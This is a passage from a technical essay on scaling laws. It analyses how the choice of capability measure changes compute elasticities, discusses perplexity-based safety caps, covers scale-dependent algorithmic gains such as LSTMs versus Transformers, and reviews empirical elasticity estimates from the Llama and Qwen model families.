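Suppose Y has a constant, nonzero elasticity γ. Then Z has a constant elasticity only if the bracket, d log h / d log Y, equals the same number m at every level of Y. Integrating gives h(Y) = k · Y^m, so h must be a power function, and the elasticity of Z is mγ.

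For example, if the time horizon has an elasticity of 0.454, its square root has an elasticity of 0.227 at every horizon. Its logarithm has an elasticity of 0.11 at a horizon of 60 minutes and 0.07 at 600 minutes. These last two figures depend on measuring the horizon in minutes, because changing the unit adds a constant to the logarithm.

A claim of constant elasticity is therefore about both the technology and the scale used to measure output. If the scale can be chosen freely, the claim has no content for a single training method, because some scale always makes the elasticity constant. When output rises with compute along any curve Y = f(C), a researcher can define a new measure Z = [f⁻¹(Y)]^γ, where f⁻¹(Y) is the compute the method needs to reach Y. Z then equals C^γ, so its elasticity is γ at every level of compute.

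When there are several methods, the same output scale has to give a constant elasticity for all of them. If Y = F(AC) and F is increasing, the scale Z = [F⁻¹(Y)]^γ does this, because Z = (AC)^γ. A constant elasticity is more informative when the scale has a meaning of its own, such as minutes of human work or dollars of revenue.

### Loss and its floor

In the usual scaling law, training loss falls towards a floor:

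loss = u + v · C^(−s)

Here u is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and v and s are positive constants. Differentiating gives

elasticity of loss = −s · (loss − u) / loss

The fraction is the avoidable share of the loss. It shrinks as models improve, so the elasticity of the total loss approaches zero. The loss above the floor, v · C^(−s), has a constant elasticity of −s.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from the Chinchilla scaling law that halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the training compute. This implies s = log 2 / log 90, or 0.154. If half the initial loss is above the floor, the elasticity of total loss is −0.077 at the start, −0.051 after a hundredfold increase in compute and −0.016 after a millionfold increase.

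Subtracting the floor gives the right elasticity only if the floor's value is known. If a researcher in this example sets the floor 10% too low, the measured elasticity changes from −0.14 to −0.08 over the same millionfold range, although the true elasticity is −0.154 throughout.

### Accuracy, odds and Elo ratings

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share p of questions that a model gets right. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose the odds follow a power law with exponent γ. Accuracy is odds/(1 + odds), and the transformation rule gives

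elasticity of accuracy = γ · (1 − p)

The elasticity of accuracy falls from 0.9γ at 10% accuracy to 0.1γ at 90%. If γ is 0.4, raising accuracy from 10% to 50% takes 243 times as much compute, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes another factor of 243, because each step multiplies the odds by nine. Accuracy rises fivefold in the first step but only 1.8-fold in the second.

Some evidence supports this form. A power law in the odds is the same as a logistic, S-shaped curve of accuracy against log compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted such curves to two large collections of test questions, BIG-bench and MMLU.

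Their own derivation gives a slightly different S-shape. It assumes that an answer consists of T tokens, that the model must get every one right, and that each token is independently right with probability exp(−loss), counting only the loss above the floor. Accuracy p is then exp(−T · loss), and its elasticity is s · (−ln p). This elasticity falls about 22-fold, from 2.3s at 10% accuracy to 0.1s at 90%, whereas under the logistic curve it falls ninefold.

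When errors are rare, the error rate in this derivation is roughly T · loss, so it follows a power law with elasticity −s. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine. With s at 0.154, each extra nine would take about three million times the compute.

Games have a similar pair of measures. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a positive strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating, used in chess, expresses this strength on a logarithmic scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference. Jones (2021) trained systems to play the board game Hex, and Neumann and Gros (2022) did the same for Connect Four and Pentago. Fogelson and colleagues report that Elo rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Bradley-Terry strength therefore roughly followed a power law in compute.

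If ten times the compute adds 200 Elo points, strength rises 3.2-fold, which is an elasticity of 0.5. The Elo rating itself would have an elasticity of 0.087 at 1,000 points and 0.043 at 2,000, but these figures mean very little because the zero of the Elo scale is a convention. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the elasticity without changing any predicted result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

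The ECI resembles Elo in this respect. If it rises by 6.5 points for each unit of ln C, or about 15 points for ten times the compute, its elasticity is 6.5/ECI. A model at 100 points would have an elasticity of 0.065. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.99 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, would have an elasticity of 0.042. The exponential of the index would have an elasticity of 6.5 at every level.

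Comparing that much larger number with 0.454 is meaningless, because the elasticity depends on how capability is defined. Defining capability as 10^(ECI/15) is just as legitimate and gives an elasticity of about 1.

The statistical model behind the ECI gives a reason to prefer some exponential of the index to the index itself. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark is an S-shaped function of its capability. If the function is logistic, the odds of success on each benchmark are a power of exp(ECI). If the index is also linear in log compute, the odds on every benchmark follow a power law in compute, with a larger exponent on benchmarks that separate models more sharply. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the index and compress others, so the index might no longer be linear in log compute.

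### Independent steps and the time horizon

Fogelson and colleagues explain why the time horizon might follow a power law, using a mechanism from theoretical work by Sinha and colleagues (2026). Suppose a task requires n steps, the model fails at each step with probability e, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives

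n = log q / log(1 − e) ≈ −log(q) / e

The approximation holds for small e. A model that fails at 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps and an 80% horizon of 22 steps. Halving its error rate doubles both horizons. So if the error rate falls as C^(−s), the horizon grows as C^s, with the same elasticity at every success rate.

The mechanism supports the power-law form, but the size of the elasticity is harder to explain. If step errors fall in proportion to the loss above the floor, s is 0.154 and so is the predicted elasticity of the horizon. That is about a third of the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured.

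Several changes to the mechanism would close the gap and still leave a power law:

- Step errors might fall as the cube of the loss above the floor.
- Models might catch their own mistakes. If a step fails only when three independent attempts all fail, e³ replaces e and the predicted elasticity is 0.46.
- The number of steps in a task might grow only as the cube root of the time it takes a human.

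None of these is well supported, and in each case the exponent of three is chosen to fit. The horizon may not follow a power law if errors cluster, or if models recover from mistakes more easily on some tasks than on others.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

The choice of measure can reverse a forecast about competition between developers. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. They assume that all developers share improvements in hardware and algorithms, so the fixed-budget developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

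They prove that the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach that limit. On a measure that has no limit and grows smoothly, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. This is the threshold because log C grows in proportion to time for both developers, so the ratio of their log C approaches a constant, and so does the difference in their log log C. A power law with a positive exponent grows much faster than log log C, so the gap on that measure widens forever.

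The table illustrates this with a leader whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year and a follower whose effective compute grows 3.5-fold a year from algorithms alone. Both start with a one-hour horizon, which has an elasticity of 0.454. The success rates come from the step mechanism.

| Years from start | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
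|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 81% | 68% |
| 2 | 11 hours | 3.1 hours | 94% | 80% |
| 5 | 400 hours | 17 hours | 99.8% | 96% |

After five years, the leader's horizon is 23 times as long as the follower's. The gap in their success rates on one-hour tasks never exceeds 15 percentage points and has shrunk to 4 by year five. Fogelson and colleagues find the same contrast when they extrapolate METR's trend and look at tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours.

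They conclude that analysts should choose a measure according to what people value. For example, a software engineer who has to check an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time gains little once accuracy is near 100%. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task keeps gaining as the agent becomes able to handle longer ones. The choice also matters for export controls on chips. The controls can preserve a lead if more capability is always more useful, but they only delay a rival if the danger lies in crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon.

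This is a good reason to state the purpose of a measure before estimating its elasticity. The theorems are less useful for forecasting, because they describe the limit as compute goes to infinity, and a curve that looks like a power law over the measured range may flatten later. Convergence can take a long time, and in a winner-takes-all market a tiny advantage may be worth as much as a large one. Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how revenue grows with compute. Revenue has a natural unit and reflects what customers will pay, but it also depends on prices and competition, so its elasticity would not describe the technology alone.

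### Quantities that do not depend on the scale

The compute savings from better algorithms don't depend on how one scores capability, as long as the scores rank models in the same order. If an old method needs five times the compute to match a new one on Y, it also needs five times the compute to match it on h(Y), for any strictly increasing function h.

The product of elasticities around a feedback loop also doesn't depend on how output is measured. Cunningham and colleagues note this for η · ε_A in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, where η is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability and ε_A is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Replacing Y with h(Y) multiplies ε_A by Y · h′(Y)/h(Y). It divides η by the same factor, because a given gain in research effort now corresponds to a different percentage gain in measured capability.

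If capability is defined as exp(ECI), for instance, ε_A is 6.5 and η has to exceed 0.15. If it is defined as 10^(ECI/15), ε_A is about 1 and η has to exceed 1. Under both definitions, a 15-point gain on the index has to raise research effort more than tenfold. The product ε_A·η is the elasticity of research effort with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Measured capability is only an intermediate step, so one could in principle estimate the product without any capability score.

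*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies on a similar cancellation. The level of AI technology in its model has no natural unit, so data can determine several of the model's elasticities only up to a common scale. That scale cancels in the ratios that determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

However, the extra term in the condition for accelerating capability depends on the scale. It is zero for exp(ECI) if the index is linear in log effective compute. It is negative for accuracy, which can't accelerate indefinitely because it can't exceed 100%.

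### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 the choice of measure became a practical issue for AI companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so its logarithm is the loss. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

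OpenAI's published log-perplexity on text outside the training data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is only 23%, but how much progress it represents depends on the floor. If the exponent of 0.154 applied to OpenAI's data, the fall would correspond to 5.6 times the effective compute with a floor of zero and 61 times with a floor of 0.5.

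A limit requires the measure to rank models in roughly the right order of capability. It doesn't require a constant elasticity or even a particular scale, since a cap on loss and the corresponding cap on perplexity would stop exactly the same models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections, including that the measure covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

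*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures this objection is based on. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

These figures also show a limit of the transformation rule. The rule requires one measure to be a function of the other, and no function can turn a single value of loss into scores of both 127 and 149. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. If C includes the compute for that stage, the elasticity of pretraining loss with respect to this part of C is zero, while the elasticity of capability is positive.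 Pretraining loss and the ECI are then different outputs, each with its own production function.

Open models allow a rough estimate of how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from the log-perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point annual trend among the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity could therefore at most halve the rate of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies facing a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training, a concern Kaplan also raised.

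Comparing different companies' models is harder still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but noted that scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers and got similar results with web text, code and other material, so the choice of data may matter less than critics feared. Deliberate manipulation remains a problem. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

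Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training (such as the ECI), tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, but companies would have to agree on which benchmarks to use. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's ECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because Anthropic calculates them partly from internal benchmarks.

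## Algorithms that help more at larger scale

The compute that a better training method saves may depend on the size of the training run, though it doesn't depend on how one scores capability. An architecture that saves a little compute in a small experiment can save almost all of the compute in a large one. Researchers call such an algorithm scale-dependent. Each method can still have a constant compute elasticity, as in Y = g(A) · C^γ(A), if the constants differ between methods.

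### The gain from switching methods

Suppose that loss above the floor is a₁ · C^(−α₁) under an old method and a₂ · C^(−α₂) under a new one. The floor is the same for both. A developer trains a model with the old method and compute C. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method reaches the same loss:

a₁ · C^(−α₁) = a₂ · C′^(−α₂)

The compute-equivalent gain, f, is C divided by C′. Solving for C′ gives

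f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale, so one number describes the improvement, as the effective-compute assumption requires. If α₂ is larger than α₁, the gain rises without limit as compute grows, and the new method is worse than the old one below some level of compute.

In terms of the new run's compute, the same gain is

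(a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) · C′^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

Anyone who quotes a gain "at 10^22 operations" therefore has to say which of the two runs used that much.

### LSTMs and Transformers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can access any earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on the same web text, with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter. They also trained an older style of Transformer by reversing four later improvements, including changes to the activation function and to how the model encodes word positions. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

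With the floor set at a loss of 1.9, power laws fitted all three architectures closely.

| Architecture | Exponent, α | Coefficient, a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Older Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Putting the fitted values into the formulas shows how quickly the gap widens. The last two rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the range of the experiments, and all the gains are approximate because the published exponents are rounded.

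| Compute (operations) | Gain if the Transformer uses this much | Gain if the LSTM uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 10^17 | 37 | 14 |
| 10^20 | 540 | 94 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,600 | 360 |

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. The gain can be indexed by the old method's compute or by the new method's, and in the bottom row the two differ by a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by the old method's compute, but their estimate of historical progress matches the calculation that uses the new method's.

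### Reconstructing a decade of progress

The estimate they set out to explain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every calendar year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency if it is extended from 2014 to 2023, an extrapolation they called naive. Their data contained no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some innovations might work only at large scale.

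Their main model could not have detected much dependence on scale, because they gave the Transformer the same exponents as older networks and let it lower the loss only by a fixed proportion. The estimated gain is therefore nearly constant, at 6.6 for 10^22 operations and 7.2 for 10^25, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 for the larger budget.

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with gains measured at small scale. They multiplied their own factor of 7.9 by estimates from other studies for better data (3), better tokenizers (1.6) and mixture-of-experts models (2), which use only part of the network for each token. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained. They then extrapolated their fits to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget they assign to 2023.

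| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent and make up 88% of the total. (Some sources still give an earlier total of 6,930.) The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations, or errors in the exponents.

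The second row is calculated rather than measured. It shows how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule, assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct. Under Kaplan's rule, loss above the floor is the sum of two terms, which fall as C^(−0.25) and C^(−0.08). The slower-falling term dominates in large runs because the model gets too little data for its size. Kaplan's rule therefore doesn't have a constant elasticity, whereas Chinchilla's has a constant elasticity of 0.154. The compute gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule is a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 46 at 10^25.

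The total of 3,360 is much less certain than it looks. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 operations held at its fitted value, would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The choice of budget matters as much, since at 10^25 operations, which Ho and colleagues took as typical of leading models in 2024, the fitted curves put the gain from LSTM to modern Transformer alone at about 47,000. The match with the older estimate is therefore weak evidence for either figure. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger, because the growth appears within the measured range.

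### Consequences for effective compute

These fits are a real case where the effective-compute assumption fails. The Transformer is about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small run and, by extrapolation, thousands of times as efficient in a large one.

The elasticity of output with respect to algorithms, A, can change with training compute even when the elasticity with respect to compute is constant. Switching to the modern Transformer lowers the loss above the floor by 12% at 10^15 operations and by 42% at 1.3 × 10^22. If output is defined as the inverse of the loss above the floor, the average elasticity of output with respect to A is 4.5 times as large at the second budget as at the first, whichever two values of A are assigned to the two architectures. Each architecture's compute elasticity is the same at both budgets.

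Measured algorithmic progress also comes to depend on the algorithm one starts from. Suppose developers train the same Transformer every year with four times as much compute and discover nothing new. Output then grows at a rate of 0.093 · g_C. A forecaster who estimates algorithmic progress as a residual, g_Y/γ − g_C, gets zero with the Transformer's elasticity. With the LSTM's elasticity of 0.067, the same data give

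g_A = (0.093/0.067 − 1) · g_C = 0.39 · g_C

which is growth of 71% a year. Both answers are correct statements about compute savings, but only the first describes what research added during those years.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts Transformers whose compute grows exponentially. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Years of exponential progress relative to an old algorithm can therefore coincide with no progress relative to current ones. For the same reason, progress at a fixed, small budget has been much slower than at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was perhaps 20-fold over the decade for runs of 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

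### An extreme case

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a production function in which algorithms are useless without the compute to exploit them. In the notation used here it is

Y = min(A, C) · C

When C is below A, output is C², so the compute elasticity is 2 and better algorithms add nothing. When C is above A, output is A · C, so the elasticities with respect to compute and algorithms are both 1. The compute elasticity is constant in each region, but the function as a whole isn't Cobb-Douglas. A researcher who tested a method only at values of C below A, or only at values above it, would find a straight line on logarithmic axes and miss the kink at C = A.

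Take two methods with A = 10 and A = 1,000.

| Compute under the old method | Output | Compute under the new method for the same output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The new method appears to give no benefit in small experiments. Its gain grows with compute, as in the LSTM comparison, but stops growing at 100. Two power laws with different exponents would have implied further growth, so there is reason to be cautious about extrapolating from models with 29 million parameters.

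As with the earlier CES function, if A and C had always been equal, output would look the same as under a Cobb-Douglas function, in this case Y = A · C. If compute then stopped growing, output under Cobb-Douglas would keep rising as fast as algorithms improved, but under the other function it would stay at C² however good the algorithms became. Better algorithms would then no longer speed up research by raising capability.

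### Within the Transformer family

Forecasters mostly compare Transformers with other Transformers, so the LSTM result matters to them only if exponents also vary among Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found little sign of this. Their older and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and at a loss of 5.3 the four improvements together gave a gain of only 1.33. The product of the four gains measured separately is 3.55, so even scale-independent gains don't simply multiply. Changing the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, also left the exponent almost unchanged.

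Other work also suggests that exponents change little as algorithms improve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports large-scale loss exponents of 0.029 to 0.030 across optimizers. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which exponents improved over time and found the effect negligible, although versions with and without it predicted new data about equally well. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that generic features of current language models fix the exponents, and that data and architecture affect only the coefficients. If so, the separable form g(A) · C^γ is right for all these models. Their argument is consistent with the LSTM result, since they expect that a different class of models could have better exponents.

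Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They began training with a shallower Transformer and deepened it partway through by copying a block of its layers. The gain over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 operations to 1.55 at 10^20. A further run with eight times the largest compute in the fit did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted. The gain rose from 1.12 to 1.25 even for a small change to how information passes between blocks of layers, which added no parameters.

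The disagreement is small. By the formula above, a rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range makes the new exponent about 4% larger. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the modern Transformer's exponent is also about 4% larger than the older one's, and they call the two near-identical. The LSTM's and the modern Transformer's exponents differ by 39%. A 4% difference multiplies the gain by only 1.09 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a separable function is a good approximation over a few orders of magnitude, but over seven the gain would nearly double.

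Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious problem for the separable form. Gundlach and colleagues judged these models too hard to test at small scale, so they assumed a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains over ordinary Transformers, sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. If these results are right, the scale-dependent share of past progress is above 88%. The example in which mixture-of-experts models show no progress relative to ordinary Transformers would also fail, because their advantage would grow each year.

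### Tuning

A badly tuned method can appear to have a worse exponent than it has. When Chen and colleagues reused the standard Transformer's training settings for one of their variants, the variant lost its advantage in the exponent. They suggest that earlier studies missed such effects because those studies didn't tune each architecture separately.

The same problem could have exaggerated the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs, but apart from the learning rate, they took most of the LSTM settings from a 2017 study. Their Transformer exponent agrees with an independent range of 0.092 to 0.106, but they found very little research on how LSTMs scale. Training on sequences of only 128 tokens may have favoured the LSTM, however, because Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer text.

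Earlier comparisons are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found the same data exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent network, and a 2022 study of translation that found little difference between Transformers and LSTM-Transformer hybrids. Neither compared a pure LSTM with a pure Transformer. A 2021 study of speech models did, and found a steeper exponent for the Transformer. The exponents seem likely to differ, but their ratio is uncertain, and the extrapolated gains depend heavily on it.

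### Results beyond pretraining loss

These exponents all describe loss, but the forecasts are about what models can do. If the time horizon depended on loss above the floor through a single power law, the horizon elasticities of the LSTM and the Transformer would have the same ratio as their loss exponents. That relation no longer holds once models are trained further after pretraining, and nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this further training changes with scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, partly because small models stop improving at much lower performance, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

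Benchmarks provide some evidence that algorithms can help more at larger scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that the standard Transformer would need 2.5 times as much compute as their method to match the smallest GPT-3 model on a collection of tasks. The ratio grew to 3.5 for the largest GPT-3 model, although the larger comparisons rely on extrapolated curves.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers the same question for general capability scores. Its main analysis assumes that, for each training method, the capability score rises linearly with log compute, and that better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope. If capability is the exponential of the score, this gives the separable form. An appendix considers algorithms that make the line steeper, which would produce larger gains at larger compute budgets. Testing this requires comparing old and new models trained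 with equal compute, at several very different compute levels, and the paper leaves it for future work.

### Research aimed at growing budgets

Past algorithms may have favoured large runs because researchers were looking for algorithms that did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that while compute was growing quickly, companies had good reason to seek methods that would pay off in their next, larger model. They had no reason to seek methods that needed far more compute than they could get, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might work on making better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. The way A and C combine in the production function would then depend partly on how fast C had been growing, so a function fitted to past data could give misleading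 forecasts for a world with fixed compute.

It is hard to say how much progress such a change of direction could bring. The small-scale record isn't encouraging, but few well-funded researchers have tried to improve it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with restricted access to advanced chips, is a partial example. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's most important innovations, such as mixture-of-experts, work best at large scale. Having fewer chips than American companies is also very different from having a compute budget that never grows.

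Josephson argues that the largest advances need a lot of compute to discover as well as to use. His team tested several innovations on a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5, while one designed for large models gave none. The team tested only one model size and relied on the literature to decide which innovations were scale-dependent, so the experiment can't show how the gains grow with scale.

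The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal an effect that depends on scale. If he is right, researchers could still find many such algorithms after a freeze at today's level of compute. Forethought adds that larger budgets make these algorithms easier to recognise, since even a clumsy Transformer would now beat a well-tuned LSTM by a wide margin. It concludes that capping the size of training runs would slow progress more than a constant gain implies, and that restricting algorithm research while compute keeps growing would slow it less.

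## What measurements of the elasticity show

Whitfill and colleagues made the most direct measurement of the compute elasticity of the time horizon, obtaining 0.454 by comparing models within two open families. Most other published figures come from comparisons in which training methods also varied, or are for a different output. In several datasets the elasticity appears lower for larger models, but each dataset has flaws that could produce this pattern.

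### The Llama and Qwen test

If the elasticity is constant and output depends only on effective compute, then plotting output against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models that share a training method, and the slope should be the same for every method. Whitfill and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to test this because each family comes in several sizes and, in their judgment, distillation and data quality varied little between sizes.

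They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and advise giving the Llama horizons less weight. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. On GPQA, a science benchmark, they left out the smallest Qwen model because even the next size up scored close to random guessing.

They then fitted one equation to 30 data points:

log horizon = constant for each family and benchmark + γ · log C

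A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left.

But the points levelled off at the top, perhaps because all three Llama models share a training set of about 15 trillion tokens, far more than is ideal for the smallest model. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla loss formula to adjust compute for this imbalance.

| Change in model size | Increase in actual compute | Increase in adjusted compute |
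|---|---|---|
| 8 to 70 billion parameters | 8.8× | 17× |
| 70 to 405 billion parameters | 5.8× | 5.2× |

If the horizon has a constant elasticity of 0.454 with respect to adjusted compute, then on a graph of actual compute the elasticity would appear to fall from 0.59 in the first step to 0.43 in the second. An uneven balance of model size and data can therefore make a power law look curved.

With adjusted compute, the shared slope explained 94.9% of the variation. This fit gives the elasticity of 0.454, so the estimate applies to a developer who divides extra compute well between model size and data.

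The good fit is weaker evidence for a constant elasticity than it seems. If the elasticity fell steadily from 0.65 to 0.25 across the measured range, a straight line would still explain 98.7% of the variation, assuming evenly spaced models and no measurement error. The 30 points also represent at most ten models, since Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes and Qwen 2.5 in seven, so a model that is unusually good for its compute can distort several points at once. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

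### Evidence of curvature

Whitfill and colleagues tried a curved fit in which the elasticity is proportional to C^ρ and ρ is negative. It explained 97.2% of the variation, including almost half of what the straight lines had missed. An improvement that large would be unlikely to arise by chance among 30 independent points, but these points are not independent.

Three explanations seem plausible. The first is that the adjustment for model size and data was imperfect. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to older models trained on different text. If a shortage of data holds back the largest models more than the formula implies, the adjustment leaves some false curvature.

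Benchmark ceilings could have the same effect. Once a Qwen model answers most questions correctly, a better model can't score much higher, so the inferred horizon rises too slowly. The Llama horizons don't have this problem because they come from METR's own tasks. A separate estimate of ρ for Llama would therefore be useful, but it would use only three models, the minimum needed to detect a bend.

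The third explanation is that returns to compute really do diminish. If the elasticity fell to 0.3, doubling the horizon under a fixed method would take ten times the compute instead of 4.6 times. A falling elasticity therefore lengthens the forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven, because more of the compute needed has to come after its growth has slowed. For that forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training takes a tenth of research and development compute, and chose the value of λ/β that best matched past horizons.

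The historical trend is hard to reconcile with a falling elasticity alone. If ρ were −0.05, a value chosen for illustration, six years of compute growing fourfold a year would cut the elasticity by a third. Horizon growth would then slow by a third if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. In METR's data, horizon growth sped up instead. Returns to compute could still have diminished under each method if better algorithms made up for it.

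### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Cunningham and colleagues consider their compute elasticity of 6.5 the best-measured term in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They obtained it by regressing the ECI on the logarithm of compute across models. They describe no control for changes in training methods, so the figure is best read as a trend slope.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, provides a check by estimating the slope both within model families and across all models, on its own capability scale. Epoch AI later rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. If we use the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the conversion, one unit on the original scale equals about 29 ECI points. The paper also relates its scale to METR's time horizon, with the horizon proportional to exp(3.69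 × capability), so multiplying a slope by 3.69 gives a rough elasticity for the horizon.

| Models compared | Slope on the original scale | ECI points from 10× compute | Implied horizon elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 12 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 14 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 8 | 0.44 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 15 | 0.81 |

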